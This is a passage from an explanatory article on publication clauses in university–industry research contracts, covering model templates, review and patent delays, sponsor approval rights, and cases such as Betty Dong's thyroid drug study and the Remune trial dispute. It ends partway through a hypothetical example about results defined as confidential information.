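# Freedom-to-publish clauses in university–industry research contracts

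## Research contracts between universities and companies

A publication clause in a research contract sets who may publish the results, when, and after what review. When a company funds university research, the clause usually lets the company read a paper before the researcher submits it and delay submission for a short, fixed time, mainly to leave time for a patent application, but not prevent publication. Universities call this freedom to publish, and many will not accept company funding without it.

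The contract is usually a sponsored research agreement, under which a company pays a university to carry out a defined research project. Businesses funded $6.36 billion of the $117.7 billion that American universities spent on research in fiscal year 2024, or 5.4%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal government funded 55%. Business funding has grown by about 70% since 2014, not adjusted for inflation, but its share of the total has barely changed from 5.5%. About half of business funding goes to the health sciences. Computer and information sciences received $188 million, or 3%.

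### The parties and who signs

The parties to a research contract are the company, called the sponsor, and the university. The principal investigator, who leads the project, is usually not a party. The National Academies' *Research Agreement*, a model contract drawn up by university and industry representatives in 1988, has a blank for the investigator's name but signature lines only for the sponsor and the university. Under Ohio State's *Gift Agreement* guidance, faculty and staff cannot sign legally binding documents on the university's behalf; an official with delegated authority must sign them. The Driver Interface Group, a research team at the University of Michigan, sends sponsors' questions about confidentiality and patents to the university's contracts office because the team cannot bind the university. Most research universities have such an office, often called the sponsored-programs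 office, which negotiates and signs research contracts.

Researchers also take on duties of their own. Sample language in the Government-University-Industry Research Roundtable's *Intellectual Property Rights in Industry-Sponsored University Research* (1993), a guide for negotiators, requires every faculty member, student and research fellow on a project to promise in writing, before starting, to assign any resulting inventions to the university. Some universities also require investigators to personally sign a confidentiality agreement covering the sponsor's information, while others accept that liability themselves. Graduate students take no part in the negotiation, but they cannot finish their degrees without a thesis that other people can read.

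### From negotiation to published paper

A project normally begins when a researcher and a company discuss what to study. The sponsored-programs office then turns the idea into a contract, starting from a template or, if it has worked with the company before, from their last contract. Michigan has negotiated terms in place with General Motors, Ford, IBM and Intel, among others, because, according to the Driver Interface Group, renegotiating every contract costs both sides too much and delays the work.

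The project description often gets less care than it needs. *The Research Agreement*, a 1982–83 law journal article by Donald Fowler, general counsel of the California Institute of Technology, warned that patent and publication rights often depend on how the contract defines the project's scope. Loose definitions had already led to costly disputes over who owned inventions a researcher made during the project but not necessarily as part of it.

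After both sides sign, the company pays on a schedule, and the university sends progress reports and meets the company's staff. The university promises effort but no particular finding. Fowler compared guaranteeing a research result to a doctor guaranteeing a cure. When the researcher has something to publish, the company receives a copy and has a fixed number of days, called the review period, to read it. If the company finds a patentable invention, there may be a further patent delay while the university files an application. The manuscript then goes to a journal. Under the National Academies model, either side may end the contract on 90 days' notice, but the publication article remains in force afterward. The company therefore cannot suppress the results by canceling the project, and the university must still show it the paper.

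When one company hires another to develop something, the client typically owns the results. Contreras (2022), in *Academic Technology Transfer*, describes sponsored university research as in effect a service contract, but one in which the company usually does not automatically own the resulting intellectual property. An established company more often gets an option, meaning a limited time in which to ask for a license. A sponsor that wants a say over disclosure therefore usually has to get it through the publication and confidentiality clauses.

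### Gifts, consulting, testing and trials

Companies also pay for university work in other ways. How an arrangement is labelled affects which office handles it and whether anyone expects it to produce a paper.

- A gift comes with mainly philanthropic intent and buys no research results; the donor may ask for copies of publications but, under the University of Washington's *Is it a Service, Sponsored Program, or a Gift?*, may not restrict them.
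- A consulting contract hires an individual professor for advice, and the university's contracts office may never see it.
- A paid testing service is a fee-for-service job done mainly for the customer's benefit, and it does not typically lead to a publication.
- A clinical trial agreement is a contract between a trial's sponsor and the hospital or university that runs the trial at its site.

Some arrangements do not fit a single category, such as gift or research contract. Fowler gives the example of a company that pays $250,000 a year, with $200,000 for a specified project and $50,000 as a grant that the researcher can spend on any research. He also describes industrial associate programs as "half-way houses" between gifts and research contracts. In these programs, many companies each pay an annual fee for seminars, publications and some access to faculty. The University of Washington tells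 its staff to consider each transaction as a whole and not to rely on how they classified the same funder's money before.

In clinical trials, drug companies customarily claim ownership of the case-report forms, the records a site keeps on trial participants. The Roundtable guide attributes this to Food and Drug Administration requirements. The university may still keep the copyright in its final report.

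### What each side wants

The company's most pressing concern is when the results are made public. An inventor who files a US patent application has twelve months to file matching applications in most other countries, if the US filing came before any public disclosure. A conference talk given before the filing can therefore prevent the company from getting foreign patents. Delaying publication by some weeks or months gives the company time to file, and the university loses little by agreeing to wait because a patent makes the invention public anyway.

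Sometimes a company gives researchers its own confidential information, such as an unpublished process, because they need it to do the work. The university can promise not to disclose that information and still publish what it finds. Fowler considered such a promise entirely different from keeping results secret, though he thought a university was a poor place to guard confidential information because its members are used to exchanging ideas freely.

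A company may instead want the results themselves kept as a trade secret. Delaying publication is not enough in that case, because a trade secret loses its value once it is published. The Roundtable guide rules out such secrecy for sponsored university research. It adds that universities are not set up to guard secrets, least of all state universities subject to freedom-of-information laws. If secrecy was crucial to a company, Fowler advised having the research done elsewhere. He did not think the wish for secrecy illegitimate, since a trade secret often keeps a firm in its market. But he pointed out that a sponsor reads progress reports, and may have staff working on the project, months before a paper appears. In a fast-moving field, that head start may be all the protection the company needs.

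Publishing is a main reason universities do research. UIDP, a membership organization of universities and companies, cautions that restricting publication can also create tax trouble by making research look like an ordinary business activity. Students face a more immediate problem, because a two-month review that delays a professor's paper may make a doctoral student miss a graduation date or lose a job.

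The Roundtable guide describes two ways to handle sponsor review of student theses, both imperfect. The first treats theses separately from other publications, on the presumption that the sponsor has followed the student's work closely enough to have already raised any concerns. In the second, the professor asks the library to withhold the thesis until the sponsor has finished its review. The guide acknowledges that the second method has a weakness, because a thesis defense often counts as a public presentation, which the sponsor would also have to review.

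Freedom to publish also protects the credibility of research. If a sponsor could withhold results it disliked, readers would have reason to doubt the results it allowed to be published, even if the research was sound. Fowler therefore argues that the researcher should make the final decision, listening to the sponsor's comments but not changing a paper merely because it reflects badly on the company's products.

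In the spring of 1982, Fowler tried to measure how far apart universities and companies were by sending a questionnaire to 80 research directors and vice presidents in industry and 78 people in comparable roles at 48 leading US universities. Three-quarters replied. *Impediments to Successful University-Industry Research Relationships* (Fowler, 1983) reports that the conflict between publishing and protecting proprietary information was the universities' greatest concern out of fifteen listed obstacles, while industry ranked it sixth. Among university respondents, 82% accepted that universities should withhold results for as long as it takes to obtain patent protection, but 87% rejected withholding them for any other reason, as did 55% of industry respondents.

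The last figure matters most because a majority of the companies' research directors did not ask for the power that universities most feared. But it was a slim majority, of about 60 people at most, and lawyers, not research directors, draft the contracts. Fowler nonetheless thought that the answers suggested a workable compromise, allowing publication to be delayed only for patents, and that recently announced agreements were already adopting it.

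### Where the model clauses came from

In the early 1980s American universities and companies had no standard research contract. Fowler considered whether there should be a national "basic agreement" and decided against it because he thought every contract had to fit its situation. He left sample clauses out of *The Research Agreement* in case readers took them for models. Most of the contracts he examined allowed publication to be delayed for patenting, typically by 30 to 90 days. They generally gave the sponsor no right to refuse publication, and usually no right to read a paper before submission. Under a common arrangement, the researcher sent the manuscript to the journal and the sponsor on the same day.

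A committee of the Government-University-Industry Research Roundtable, a forum under the National Academies, wrote the 1988 model contract with the Industrial Research Institute, an association of large companies. They wanted to shorten negotiations and give newcomers a starting point. Under the contract, the sponsor recognizes that results "must be publishable" and receives a copy of each paper some months before submission. The model leaves the number of months blank. The sponsor may object only if the paper contains patentable matter that needs protection, and the resulting delay has a maximum length. The model has no article on confidential information.

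By the Roundtable's own account, universities and companies generally received the models well, but they kept arguing about intellectual property. A second task force therefore produced the 1993 guide, which offers three scenarios for who owns inventions and six forms of license for the parties to choose from. The guide states flatly that university researchers must be able to publish, and then provides a single publication clause. The clause specifies the numbers of days that were left blank in 1988 and adds a right for the sponsor to have its own confidential information deleted from the paper. In 1994 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued *Developing Sponsored Research Agreements*, guidance for the institutions it supports.

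Company representatives helped to write both Roundtable texts, so the publication terms were not just the universities' proposals. Neither text was binding, and the 1993 guide disclaims any intention of setting a standard approach. The guide covers only projects between one company and one university investigator. It leaves out clinical trials, a large omission given how much business money now goes to the health sciences.

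There is little evidence of how much the models changed actual contracts. Michigan still starts negotiations with new sponsors from the 1988 text, and the Driver Interface Group, on an undated page, calls the university's current standard contract "quite similar" to it. A 2013 review of Britain's Lambert agreements, a set of model research contracts, found that only 3% of users left them unmodified, according to UIDP. Contreras mentions a study which found that a voluntary 2007 statement by American universities on good licensing practice had very little effect on the licenses universities later signed. A well-known model clause is therefore weak evidence of what any particular contract contains.

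### Access instead of money

A company can also support research by supplying something that researchers cannot get elsewhere. In laboratory science, the usual contract for this is a material transfer agreement, which sets the conditions for sending out materials such as cell lines, DNA samples and chemical compounds. Agreements between universities tend to impose few conditions. The standard short form of the National Institutes of Health, which Contreras reprints, has eight clauses, and the only one about publications is that the recipient acknowledge the source of the material. Companies sometimes want more, such as a delay in publishing or an exclusive license to whatever the researcher discovers.

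A company can attach heavy terms to a researcher's visit even when it hands over no material. In the late 1980s, Mark Holodniy, a Stanford research fellow, went to Cetus, a small company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. To gain access, he signed a visitor's form that assigned to Cetus any invention arising from the visit. He had earlier agreed in writing to assign his inventions to Stanford, but the wording of the company's form took effect at once and Stanford's did not. Stanford later sued the firm that had bought Cetus's rights, over a blood test for HIV, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2011. The dispute was about ownership, not publication, but its outcome depended on a form the researcher himself had signed.

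In AI, an access agreement sets the terms under which a company lets outsiders study its models, data or internal records. The company provides this access instead of money or in addition to it. The outsiders may be university researchers or evaluators (people or organizations that test the company's models or review its safety claims).

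## How the standard publication clause works

The publication clause in Ohio's model contracts is only three sentences long. A working group drafted the contracts for the state's universities around 2011, and the Ohio Attorney General lent the group legal staff. One of the contracts, the Ohio Attorney General's *Master Sponsored Agreement*, is for a company that expects to fund several projects at the same university. Its publication clause takes most of its wording from the 1988 National Academies model and fills in the numbers of days that the model left blank.

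### From manuscript to submission

The researcher sends the sponsor a copy of the paper before submitting it to a journal or anyone else. The same rule covers conference talks, theses and dissertations, since any of these can make an invention public. The sponsor then has 30 days from receipt to object. The researcher must presumably hold the paper back during that time, since the sponsor's right to object would otherwise be worth little, but the clause does not say so outright. The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights*, which explains the template to businesses, calls the 30 days a "notice period".

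Contracts differ on whether to count the sponsor's review period back from submission or from publication. *Patent Clauses in Industrial Research Agreements*, an undated course text by the National Council of University Research Administrators (NCURA), apparently from the 1980s, has a sample clause that counts from the intended date of publication. Some sponsors were uncomfortable with this, partly because the university may not control when a paper appears, so some universities agreed to count from submission. Counting from publication lets the sponsor read the paper while the journal's referees do, so the review may not delay publication. When the period is counted from submission, the journal's process, which takes months, begins only after the sponsor's review.

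During the review period, the company looks for its own confidential information and for inventions worth patenting. Like the 1993 clause of the Government-University-Industry Research Roundtable, Ohio State University's *Template Sponsored Research Agreement* (2019) lets the sponsor have its confidential information deleted, but it adds that this right does not limit the researchers' freedom to publish everything else. For example, if a company gave a laboratory the secret recipe for a coating so that the laboratory could test it, the paper could report how long the coated part lasted, but not the recipe.

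How much the sponsor can delete depends on how the contract defines confidential information. The Roundtable definition covers only information that one party gives the other and designates in writing as confidential. It excludes anything already public and anything the recipient already had or works out independently. Ohio State University's wider definition also includes unmarked information that the recipient should reasonably have known was confidential. This gives the parties more to dispute when the sponsor receives a manuscript, and neither publication clause names anyone to settle disputes.

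Deletion can damage a paper if other scientists need the missing detail to repeat the work. This problem is easier to deal with before the project starts. The Roundtable suggests that the parties agree to exchange confidential information only if it is directly relevant to the project. UIDP's *Contract Accord 3*, a set of negotiating principles last revised in 2019, advises them to consider, when drafting the contract, whether publication will depend on disclosing any confidential information.

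The Ohio clause does not mention confidential information. Like the 1988 model, it allows objections only to patentable matter. But the Ohio Attorney General lists protecting the sponsor's proprietary information as one of the two usual purposes of review. The working group drafted a separate non-disclosure agreement and may have expected companies to rely on it for that protection.

If the company finds an invention in the paper, it objects, and the university holds the paper for up to 60 days after receiving the objection. During that time, the university files a patent application at the company's expense. The company and the authors can also agree on wording that leaves the invention out. When the period ends, the researcher may submit the paper whether or not anyone has filed.

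Wright State University's *Sponsored Research Agreement*, a version of the Ohio template for single projects, adds to the waiting period a requirement that the university "redact the disputed information." The clause leaves unclear whether the researcher may restore the passage after 60 days.

Many contracts try to identify inventions before the manuscript is finished. Under *Model Collaboration Agreement 3* (2018), one of Britain's Lambert agreements, the university promptly tells the company about any result it believes is patentable. NCURA describes contracts in which the sponsor monitors the research for inventions as it proceeds. When inventions are found early, the company is less likely to need to delay publication.

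### When the sponsor is silent or disagrees

A sponsor that does not reply within the 30 days loses its chance to object. The Ohio clause only implies this, but *Model Collaboration Agreement 3* states it explicitly. The company has 15 or 30 days to send a notice, depending on which figure the parties chose, and if the university receives none, it may publish. Under optional wording, the university still needs written consent to publish the company's own confidential information. One of UIDP's principles is that a company's right to review should not restrict publication "through inaction".

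Under the Ohio clause, a sponsor may not object to a paper on the grounds that it finds the statistics weak or that the results make its product look bad. The sponsor can send comments, but the researcher can submit the paper unchanged once the 30 days are over.

A company could disguise such a complaint as a patent objection. To guard against this, Ohio's clause requires patentable matter "that needs protection", and the British agreement requires the company's opinion to be reasonable. The limit on the delay probably protects researchers more than this wording does. An objection can delay publication by 60 days at most, so a university would seldom gain much by disputing it.

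The Ohio clause does not address revised papers. Journals usually ask for changes, and a sponsor could claim another 30 days to read the new version. A sentence limiting any second review to new material would prevent this.

### Why patents justify a short delay

A patent office grants a patent only if the invention is new compared with everything that was public before the applicant filed. This includes the inventor's own paper, as well as a talk, a poster or a thesis on an open library shelf, if it reveals enough for a skilled reader to carry out the invention.

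US law gives inventors a one-year grace period to apply for a patent after publishing an invention. The European Patent Convention has no general grace period and makes only two narrow exceptions, both for disclosures in the six months before filing. One applies when somebody else disclosed the invention in evident abuse of the inventor's rights, and the other when the inventor displayed it at an officially recognized international exhibition. The *Guidance notes supplement* to the Lambert agreements describes similar rules in Britain and China, under which early publication destroys novelty except in very narrow circumstances.

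Suppose a researcher publishes a paper on 1 June without having filed a patent application. She can apply in the United States until the following 1 June, but she loses her European rights the day the paper appears. A company interested only in the American market could often let the paper come out and file afterward. A company that wants patents abroad needs the application filed before the paper appears, but the paper can come out immediately after filing.

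Only public disclosure does this damage. Sending the manuscript to the sponsor is safe if the sponsor must keep it confidential, although the Roundtable warns that disclosures outside a confidentiality agreement may count as public. A public disclosure by the sponsor can do the same damage, so Ohio State University requires the sponsor to consult it before publicly disclosing results when that could affect the patentability of the university's inventions.

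Obtaining a patent usually takes years, but researchers can publish their paper once someone files an application. Since 1995, US law has made filing easier by allowing a provisional application, which needs a written description of the invention and any necessary drawings but no formal claims (the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers). The patent office does not examine the provisional application. The applicant keeps its filing date by filing a full application within twelve months. A patent lawyer can write the description from the manuscript, normally in days or weeks.

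A provisional application secures the date only for what it adequately describes. If the lawyer files the manuscript as is, the application may leave out variations that the researcher never tested, and the published paper may then make them harder to patent. A careful lawyer will want time to question the researcher and add to the description, so a delay of some weeks is reasonable even when the manuscript is complete.

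The 1988 and 1993 model contracts came out before provisional patent applications existed. Filing has since become easier, but the usual delay has not shortened. NCURA's old sample clause allowed 30 days for review and another 60 for filing, and Ohio State used the same periods in 2019.

### An example under the Ohio terms

A researcher sends the sponsor a manuscript on 1 March. If the sponsor does not object, the paper clears review on 31 March. If the university receives a patent objection on 31 March, the last possible day, the 60-day delay ends on 30 May. The clause cannot delay the paper beyond that date, which is 90 days after the researcher sent it.

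The delay is shorter if the company objects early, because the 60 days run from the university's receipt of the objection. An objection received on 10 March holds the paper only until 9 May. The company gets the 90 days to file that the Ohio Attorney General describes in the template only if it waits until the last day to object. This gives companies a small incentive to object late. Ohio State University avoids this by running the 60 days from the end of the review period. The paper can then be held until 30 May whenever the company objects, so a company that objects early loses no filing time, but the researcher may wait longer.

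Under the Roundtable clause, the same manuscript would clear review on 15 April. The patent delay could last until 29 June, but it would end as soon as someone filed the application. The Ohio clause does not include this condition, though its stated purpose is to give the university time to file.

The wait is more noticeable when there is a conference deadline. To submit a paper on 15 April under the Ohio terms, a researcher has to send it to the sponsor by 16 March. To leave time for the full patent delay in case the sponsor asks for it, she has to send the paper by mid-January, when she may not have finished the experiments.

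### How the templates compare

NIH publishes guidance rather than a clause. In 1994 it wrote that a delay of 30 to 60 days was generally reasonable, after a task force had reviewed 375 agreements from 100 institutions. NIH did not report in the notice how many of those agreements stayed within that range. NIH (1999) repeated the range in its guidance on obtaining research materials.

The Lambert agreements leave the length of the patent delay blank. The British government's guidance on them, *University and business collaboration agreements* (last updated in 2018), suggests one to twelve months, "or possibly more".

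| Template or guidance | Time for review | Further delay for patents | Accepted grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Attorney General | 30 days from receipt | Up to 60 days from the objection | Patents |
| Ohio State University | 30 days | Up to 60 days from the end of review | Patents; sponsor's confidential information |
| Roundtable, 1993 | 45 days | 75 days, or until filing if sooner | Patents; sponsor's confidential information |
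| NCURA, apparently 1980s | 30 days | 60 days | Patents |
| *Model Collaboration Agreement 3* | 30, 60 or 90 days' notice, with 15 or 30 days to object | A maximum number of months, left blank | Patents and similar protection; company's confidential information |
| UIDP | Limited and reasonable, no number | Limited, no number | Patents; company's confidential information |
| NIH, 1994 and 1999 | 30 to 60 days, apparently including filing | No separate period | Patents; sponsor's confidential information |

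The American templates are closer to one another than to the NIH guidance. NIH seems to have meant 30 to 60 days as the total delay, so Ohio's total of 90 days exceeds that range and the Roundtable's 120 days is double its upper figure. NIH lets institutions accept longer periods when circumstances call for them, but a university that combines NIH and company money still has reason to check the total delay and not just the review period.

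### The four tests

None of these documents lists the tests that a publication clause should pass, but most of them have four features in common. Together the four make up the university standard:

1. The review has a fixed time limit.
2. The sponsor can object only to protect patents or its own confidential information.
3. The results are not themselves confidential.
4. The researcher makes the final decision.

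All the templates support a time limit, but they differ on its length. UT System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements*, which University of Texas staff use to check sponsors' drafts, treats 10 to 60 days for review and another 30 to 90 for patents as reasonable, for a total of 40 to 150 days. UIDP supports a limit only in principle, since a company and a university can agree that a delay should be reasonable and still have very different lengths in mind.

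The Roundtable and NIH texts accept only patents and the sponsor's confidential information as grounds for objection, while Ohio State University's clause accepts only patents. The British agreement is somewhat looser, since it allows delay for "patent or other protection". The *University and business collaboration agreements* guidance narrows this by noting that some rights, such as copyright in computer programs, need no application and so justify no delay.

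The British documents differ most from the American ones on whether results can be confidential. Ohio State University defines research results separately from confidential information, and the Roundtable definition of confidential information covers only what one party discloses to the other. A laboratory's own findings therefore do not become the sponsor's confidential information. UIDP considers treating results as trade secrets generally incompatible with a university's aim of publishing.

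The Lambert agreements, by contrast, treat results as the confidential information of whichever party owns them. Under *Model Collaboration Agreement 3*, the university owns the results and the duty of confidentiality is subject to the right to publish, so little changes in practice. Most of the agreements that give the company ownership also permit academic publication, but Agreement 5, for research that a company commissions at full market rates, does not. The *University and business collaboration agreements* guidance also accepts that a company may be justified in indefinitely preventing publication of unpatentable know-how, whether the know-how was its own or came out of the project. The Lambert set therefore only partly supports the university standard.

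The American texts do not let the company decide whether a paper appears. NCURA's sample clause begins by stating that the university "is free to publish", and Ohio's lets researchers publish in journals "of their own choosing". NIH says that editorial control, approval of publications and the withholding of data all undermine the credibility of research and are unacceptable.

UIDP records some exceptions. Some universities let a company approve publications for a limited time in rare circumstances involving national security or public health, while others never do. A company may also want approval when its own employees are co-authors, though co-authors ordinarily have to agree to a paper that carries their names anyway. In research at several sites, such as a large clinical trial, a site may have to wait for the combined results before publishing its own, because its data alone may be too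 few to support a conclusion. This wait can be much longer than any patent delay.

Practice also varies for theses. Ohio State University requires the parties to work out a plan quickly if a delay could postpone a student's graduation. The British guidance offers two alternative clauses. One lets the student submit the thesis on time, but the company may require external examiners and library readers to sign confidentiality undertakings. The other bars the student from including any company-owned result without the company's written consent.

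### How long companies need

When NIH consulted on its 1994 guidance, several respondents found the proposed 30 days too constraining, and NIH raised the upper figure to 60. In 1999 it again proposed 30 days, met the same objection and again raised the upper figure to 60. A company may need its scientists to judge whether an invention works, its lawyers to judge whether anyone has already patented it, and its managers to decide whether a patent is worth the cost of filing.

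Companies also have a reason to want delays of months rather than weeks. An early result may support only a narrow patent, and more experiments could support a broader one. Once the paper is public, it counts against any later patent application for an improvement that it makes obvious. In Europe it does so immediately, even if the same inventor made the improvement. A company that publishes early may therefore help competitors and weaken its own later patents. The British guidance reflects a version of this argument in allowing for delays of a year or more, and the Lambert agreements generally give a company more rights the more it contributes.

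Universities can reply that much of this work can wait until after the filing. A provisional application gives the company twelve months to run further experiments and decide whether a full application is worth the money, though any material added in the full application gets only that application's later filing date. A long delay also burdens people who gain little from the patent, such as doctoral students, and another laboratory may publish first. The Roundtable therefore suggests shorter periods in fast-moving fields, though companies in those fields may also want time the most.

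UIDP presents the views of companies and universities separately. By its account, companies accept that a delay for filing patents is "generally sufficient" to deal with the timing of publication. Their other concern about timing is that early publication may provoke a public reaction. A company can address this by preparing the cautionary statements that securities regulators allow, without holding back the paper.

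The companies' argument is strongest when nobody noticed an invention until the manuscript arrived and it needs more experiments before a lawyer can describe it properly. Ohio's universities may negotiate such cases and, under special circumstances, agree to what the Ohio Attorney General calls "modest increases" in either period.

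## Contract wording that gives a sponsor control

A contract can say that researchers may publish and still let the sponsor prevent it. Sometimes the publication clause itself sets a condition, such as the sponsor's approval. In other contracts, the publication clause protects the right to publish, but another part of the agreement overrides it.

Staff can use the UT System checklist to find such terms by answering six questions about a sponsor's draft. Four concern the publication clause: whether the sponsor can approve papers, how long it can review them, whether it can delay them further for patents, and whether the university must wait for a joint paper. For the other two, staff check the rest of the contract to see whether the sponsor owns the data and whether the confidentiality clause covers the results. The checklist has no question about ending a study early or naming the sponsor,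 though both can affect publication.

### Approval rights

Under the checklist, staff should look for phrases such as "prior written consent" and replace words like "approve" or "consent" with "review". A sponsor whose consent is required can block a paper by not answering.

In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) examined five research agreements between Coca-Cola and public institutions in the United States and Canada, which they obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Coca-Cola's draft for the University of Toronto gave the company a right to "review and approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant or the related work. John Sievenpiper, the professor involved, objected that this was very restrictive for a supposedly unrestricted grant. The company agreed to replace the clause with a duty on both sides to consult in good faith. The change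 took many emails, which led Steele and colleagues to suspect that the original was Coca-Cola's standard wording.

Some approval rights are less obvious. The University of Nevada, Reno's *554. IRB Assessment of Clinical Trial Agreement for Sponsored Research*, last updated in August 2026, includes a sample clause that begins by accepting the university's interest in publishing both positive and negative results. The clause later requires the sponsor's approval, which "shall not be withheld unreasonably". The university may publish if the sponsor does not respond within thirty days. But if the sponsor objects, the two sides must look for "a solution that satisfies both parties", and the clause sets no deadline for the discussion. A university could challenge an unreasonable refusal in court or arbitration, but it would have to delay publication in the meantime.

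Under the same clause, the sponsor's right to delete confidential information can become a right to block a paper. If the university cannot remove the sponsor's information without harming the paper's scientific correctness, it must "prevent the publication". The sponsor therefore has the most power over papers whose science depends most on its information. The usual correction is to limit the sponsor to deletion and let the researcher decide whether the rest is worth publishing. Nevada's page also has a much simpler sample clause, which requires the university to send the sponsor a paper 30 days before submission and consider its comments in good faith.

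A document may not make clear whether a sponsor has the right to approve a publication or only to review it. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, a study of clinical trial protocols, put both rights in one category, partly because the protocols were so ambiguous.

### Betty Dong's thyroid drug study

A sponsor's right to approve publication helped delay Betty Dong's study of thyroid drugs by about seven years. The main account is Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997). In 1987 Flint Laboratories asked Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to compare its drug Synthroid with three competing preparations. Both sides expected Synthroid to do better. The contract Dong signed in May 1988 made the data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint.

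By the end of 1990 the study had found that all four preparations were equivalent. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years disputing the work, though two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong and her colleagues submitted their paper to the medical journal *JAMA* in April 1994. They withdrew it in January 1995, twelve days before it was due to appear, because the university had said it would not defend them if Boots sued. *JAMA* published the paper in April 1997, after the company's new owner, under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration, agreed not to block it.

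University policy already prohibited such clauses, but UCSF had no general requirement for a central office to check these contracts until 1993. Dong had assumed the clause was routine. The university's lawyers disagreed about how much force the clause had. The first lawyer thought it conflicted with university rules and with the purpose of the rest of the contract, and expected little trouble. A later lawyer advised withdrawing the paper because of the clause. The university could have asked a court to decide what the contract meant, but never did.

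Rennie doubts that the company would have sued if the university had stood by its researchers. He was not neutral, since he was a deputy editor of *JAMA*, which had accepted the paper. The company denied threatening the researchers and maintained that the study was flawed. The contract wording stopped the paper without a lawsuit, because it made a large damages claim plausible enough that the university would not risk one.

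The restriction also applied to only one side. In 1995, while Dong could not publish, company employees published their own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Patent delays with no end date

A clause in Law Insider's *Publication by University Sample Clauses* delays publication by "up to sixty (60) additional days" so that a company can secure adequate protection for its intellectual property. Without the sixty-day limit, the clause could delay a paper until the company considered itself protected, which could take years if protection meant a granted patent.

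The usual correction is to limit the publication delay to a fixed number of days. The UT System checklist applies this even when the sponsor's draft refers generally to protecting inventions or intellectual property without mentioning patents. Staff may accept a longer delay than usual, but they must make sure the investigator understands it before work begins.

Exceptions can extend a delay well past its stated limit. Under the first University of Nevada, Reno clause, a patent delay may last at most three months from the day the sponsor receives the paper. But if the sponsor files an application and needs to add material to it within the following year, it may ask to delay publication until the application is complete. A company that filed at the end of the three months and used the whole year could delay the paper for about fifteen months.

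Under UT System's model *Sponsored Research Agreement*, the university sends the sponsor a paper 60 days before submitting it, and the sponsor has 30 days to identify any inventions. The agreement has no separate patent delay, so this leaves about 30 days to file a patent application. The university has "final authority" over the scope and content of the paper.

### Waiting for a joint paper

When the sites in a trial must wait for a joint paper combining their results before publishing their own, the contract needs a deadline. Without one, the sponsor could prevent every site from publishing by never producing the joint paper. The first Nevada clause lets sites publish "only through coordination by" the sponsor, but each may publish its own results if no joint paper has appeared within 24 months of the study's completion.

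UT System generally accepts a publication delay of 18 to 24 months. It prefers to count from when the university finishes its part of the study, but also accepts counting from the end of the whole study. If the sponsor's draft does not mention a joint paper, staff should leave the subject out, even when the study has several sites.

The date a wait starts can matter more than its length. The Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, a standard American contract, has an 18-month wait that runs from completion of the study. According to WCG's *ACTA Template Updates* (2026), a November 2025 revision defined completion to include the final database lock, after which nobody may change the trial's data.

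Suppose a hospital finishes its part of a trial in March 2026, the last hospital finishes in March 2028, and the sponsor locks the database in September 2028. An 18-month wait before publishing would end in September 2027 if it ran from when the first of these hospitals finished, in September 2029 if it ran from the end of the trial, and in March 2030 if it ran from the database lock. A sponsor that manages the database can postpone the March 2030 date by taking longer to lock it. A contract could limit this by setting a final date after which any site may publish.

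A study site may have only its own patients' data. *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE* quotes a warning from the journal editor Jeffrey Drazen that very few centers' contracts guaranteed investigators access to the primary data from the entire study. This lets a sponsor "divide and conquer", because nobody outside the company can analyze all the patients' data together.

### Sponsor ownership of data

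Some contracts include a sentence such as "Sponsor owns these data", often in the contract's article on reports. A company may need the data for an application to a regulator, and ownership does not in itself forbid publication. But a sponsor that owns the data can argue that it never permitted a paper based on them, or demand that the university hand over every copy. The UT System checklist corrects this wording by adding a reference to the university's right to publish.

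Under the University of Texas System's *UTS125 Processing Intellectual Property Agreements*, researchers keep a license to use data and results for scholarship, whoever owns them. The license applies only "in the absence of an agreement to the contrary", so researchers can lose it by signing an agreement carelessly. It also does little for researchers who never receive the data.

James Kahn of UCSF led a trial of Remune, a treatment intended to strengthen the immune systems of people with HIV, in 2,527 patients at 77 medical centers. The sponsor, Immune Response, had signed agreements with UCSF and Harvard in 1995. The trial stopped early, in May 1999, after an independent board found no sign of clinical benefit. According to UCSF (2000), the company then refused to provide the final data unless the researchers included extra analyses it had specified and let it approve all publications.

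The researchers refused and wrote their paper from the interim data, which they estimated contained 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression in the final data. UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000) gives the dates. The researchers sent the company a manuscript on 4 July 2000, received comments on 8 August and returned a revised version on 23 August. On 1 September the company began arbitration to block publication. *JAMA* published the paper on 1 November.

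Immune Response demanded $7 million to $10 million for the harm it expected from publication. The company based its claim on confidentiality obligations, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001). The university replied that the agreements gave it the right to publish, and asked for an order requiring the company to hand over the final data.

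The company also argued that nobody should have published until all the trial's investigators had a chance to review and agree on a manuscript, BioCentury reported in *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. But UCSF said the researchers had repeatedly asked for a list of the investigators at the 77 sites and the company had refused to provide it. If the company's argument had prevailed, the company could have blocked the paper by withholding the list. It withdrew its demand for damages in September 2001, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001).

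Most of this account comes from UCSF, a party to the dispute. If it is accurate, the researchers could publish only because they already held most of the data. Under the trial's protocol they were to do the analysis, but they still did not get the final data. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the sponsor to send data to the study's statistician throughout the trial, so that the sponsor has less to withhold at the end. It can also specify that publishing a paper under the publication clause does not breach confidentiality.

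### Results defined as confidential information

The definition of confidential information is easy to overlook because it is usually in a different article from the publication clause. The UT System checklist gives an example that covers information "disclosed to or developed by" the university under the agreement. The words "or developed by" mean that the university's promise to protect the company's secrets also covers everything the laboratory finds out.

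Consider a contract with these two provisions:

- Publication: The University may publish the results. It will send the Sponsor each manuscript 30 days before submission and, if the Sponsor asks within that time, delete any Confidential Information.
- Confidentiality: The University will not disclose Confidential Information without the Sponsor's written consent until five years after this agreement ends. "Confidential Information" means information that the Sponsor gives the University in writing and marks as confidential.

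This contract passes the four tests. The company could then redefine confidential information as "information disclosed to or developed by the University under this agreement, including all results" and leave everything else, including the publication clause, unchanged.

The laboratory is testing a coating made from the company's secret recipe. It finds that coated parts fail after 400 hours, although the company advertises 1,000.

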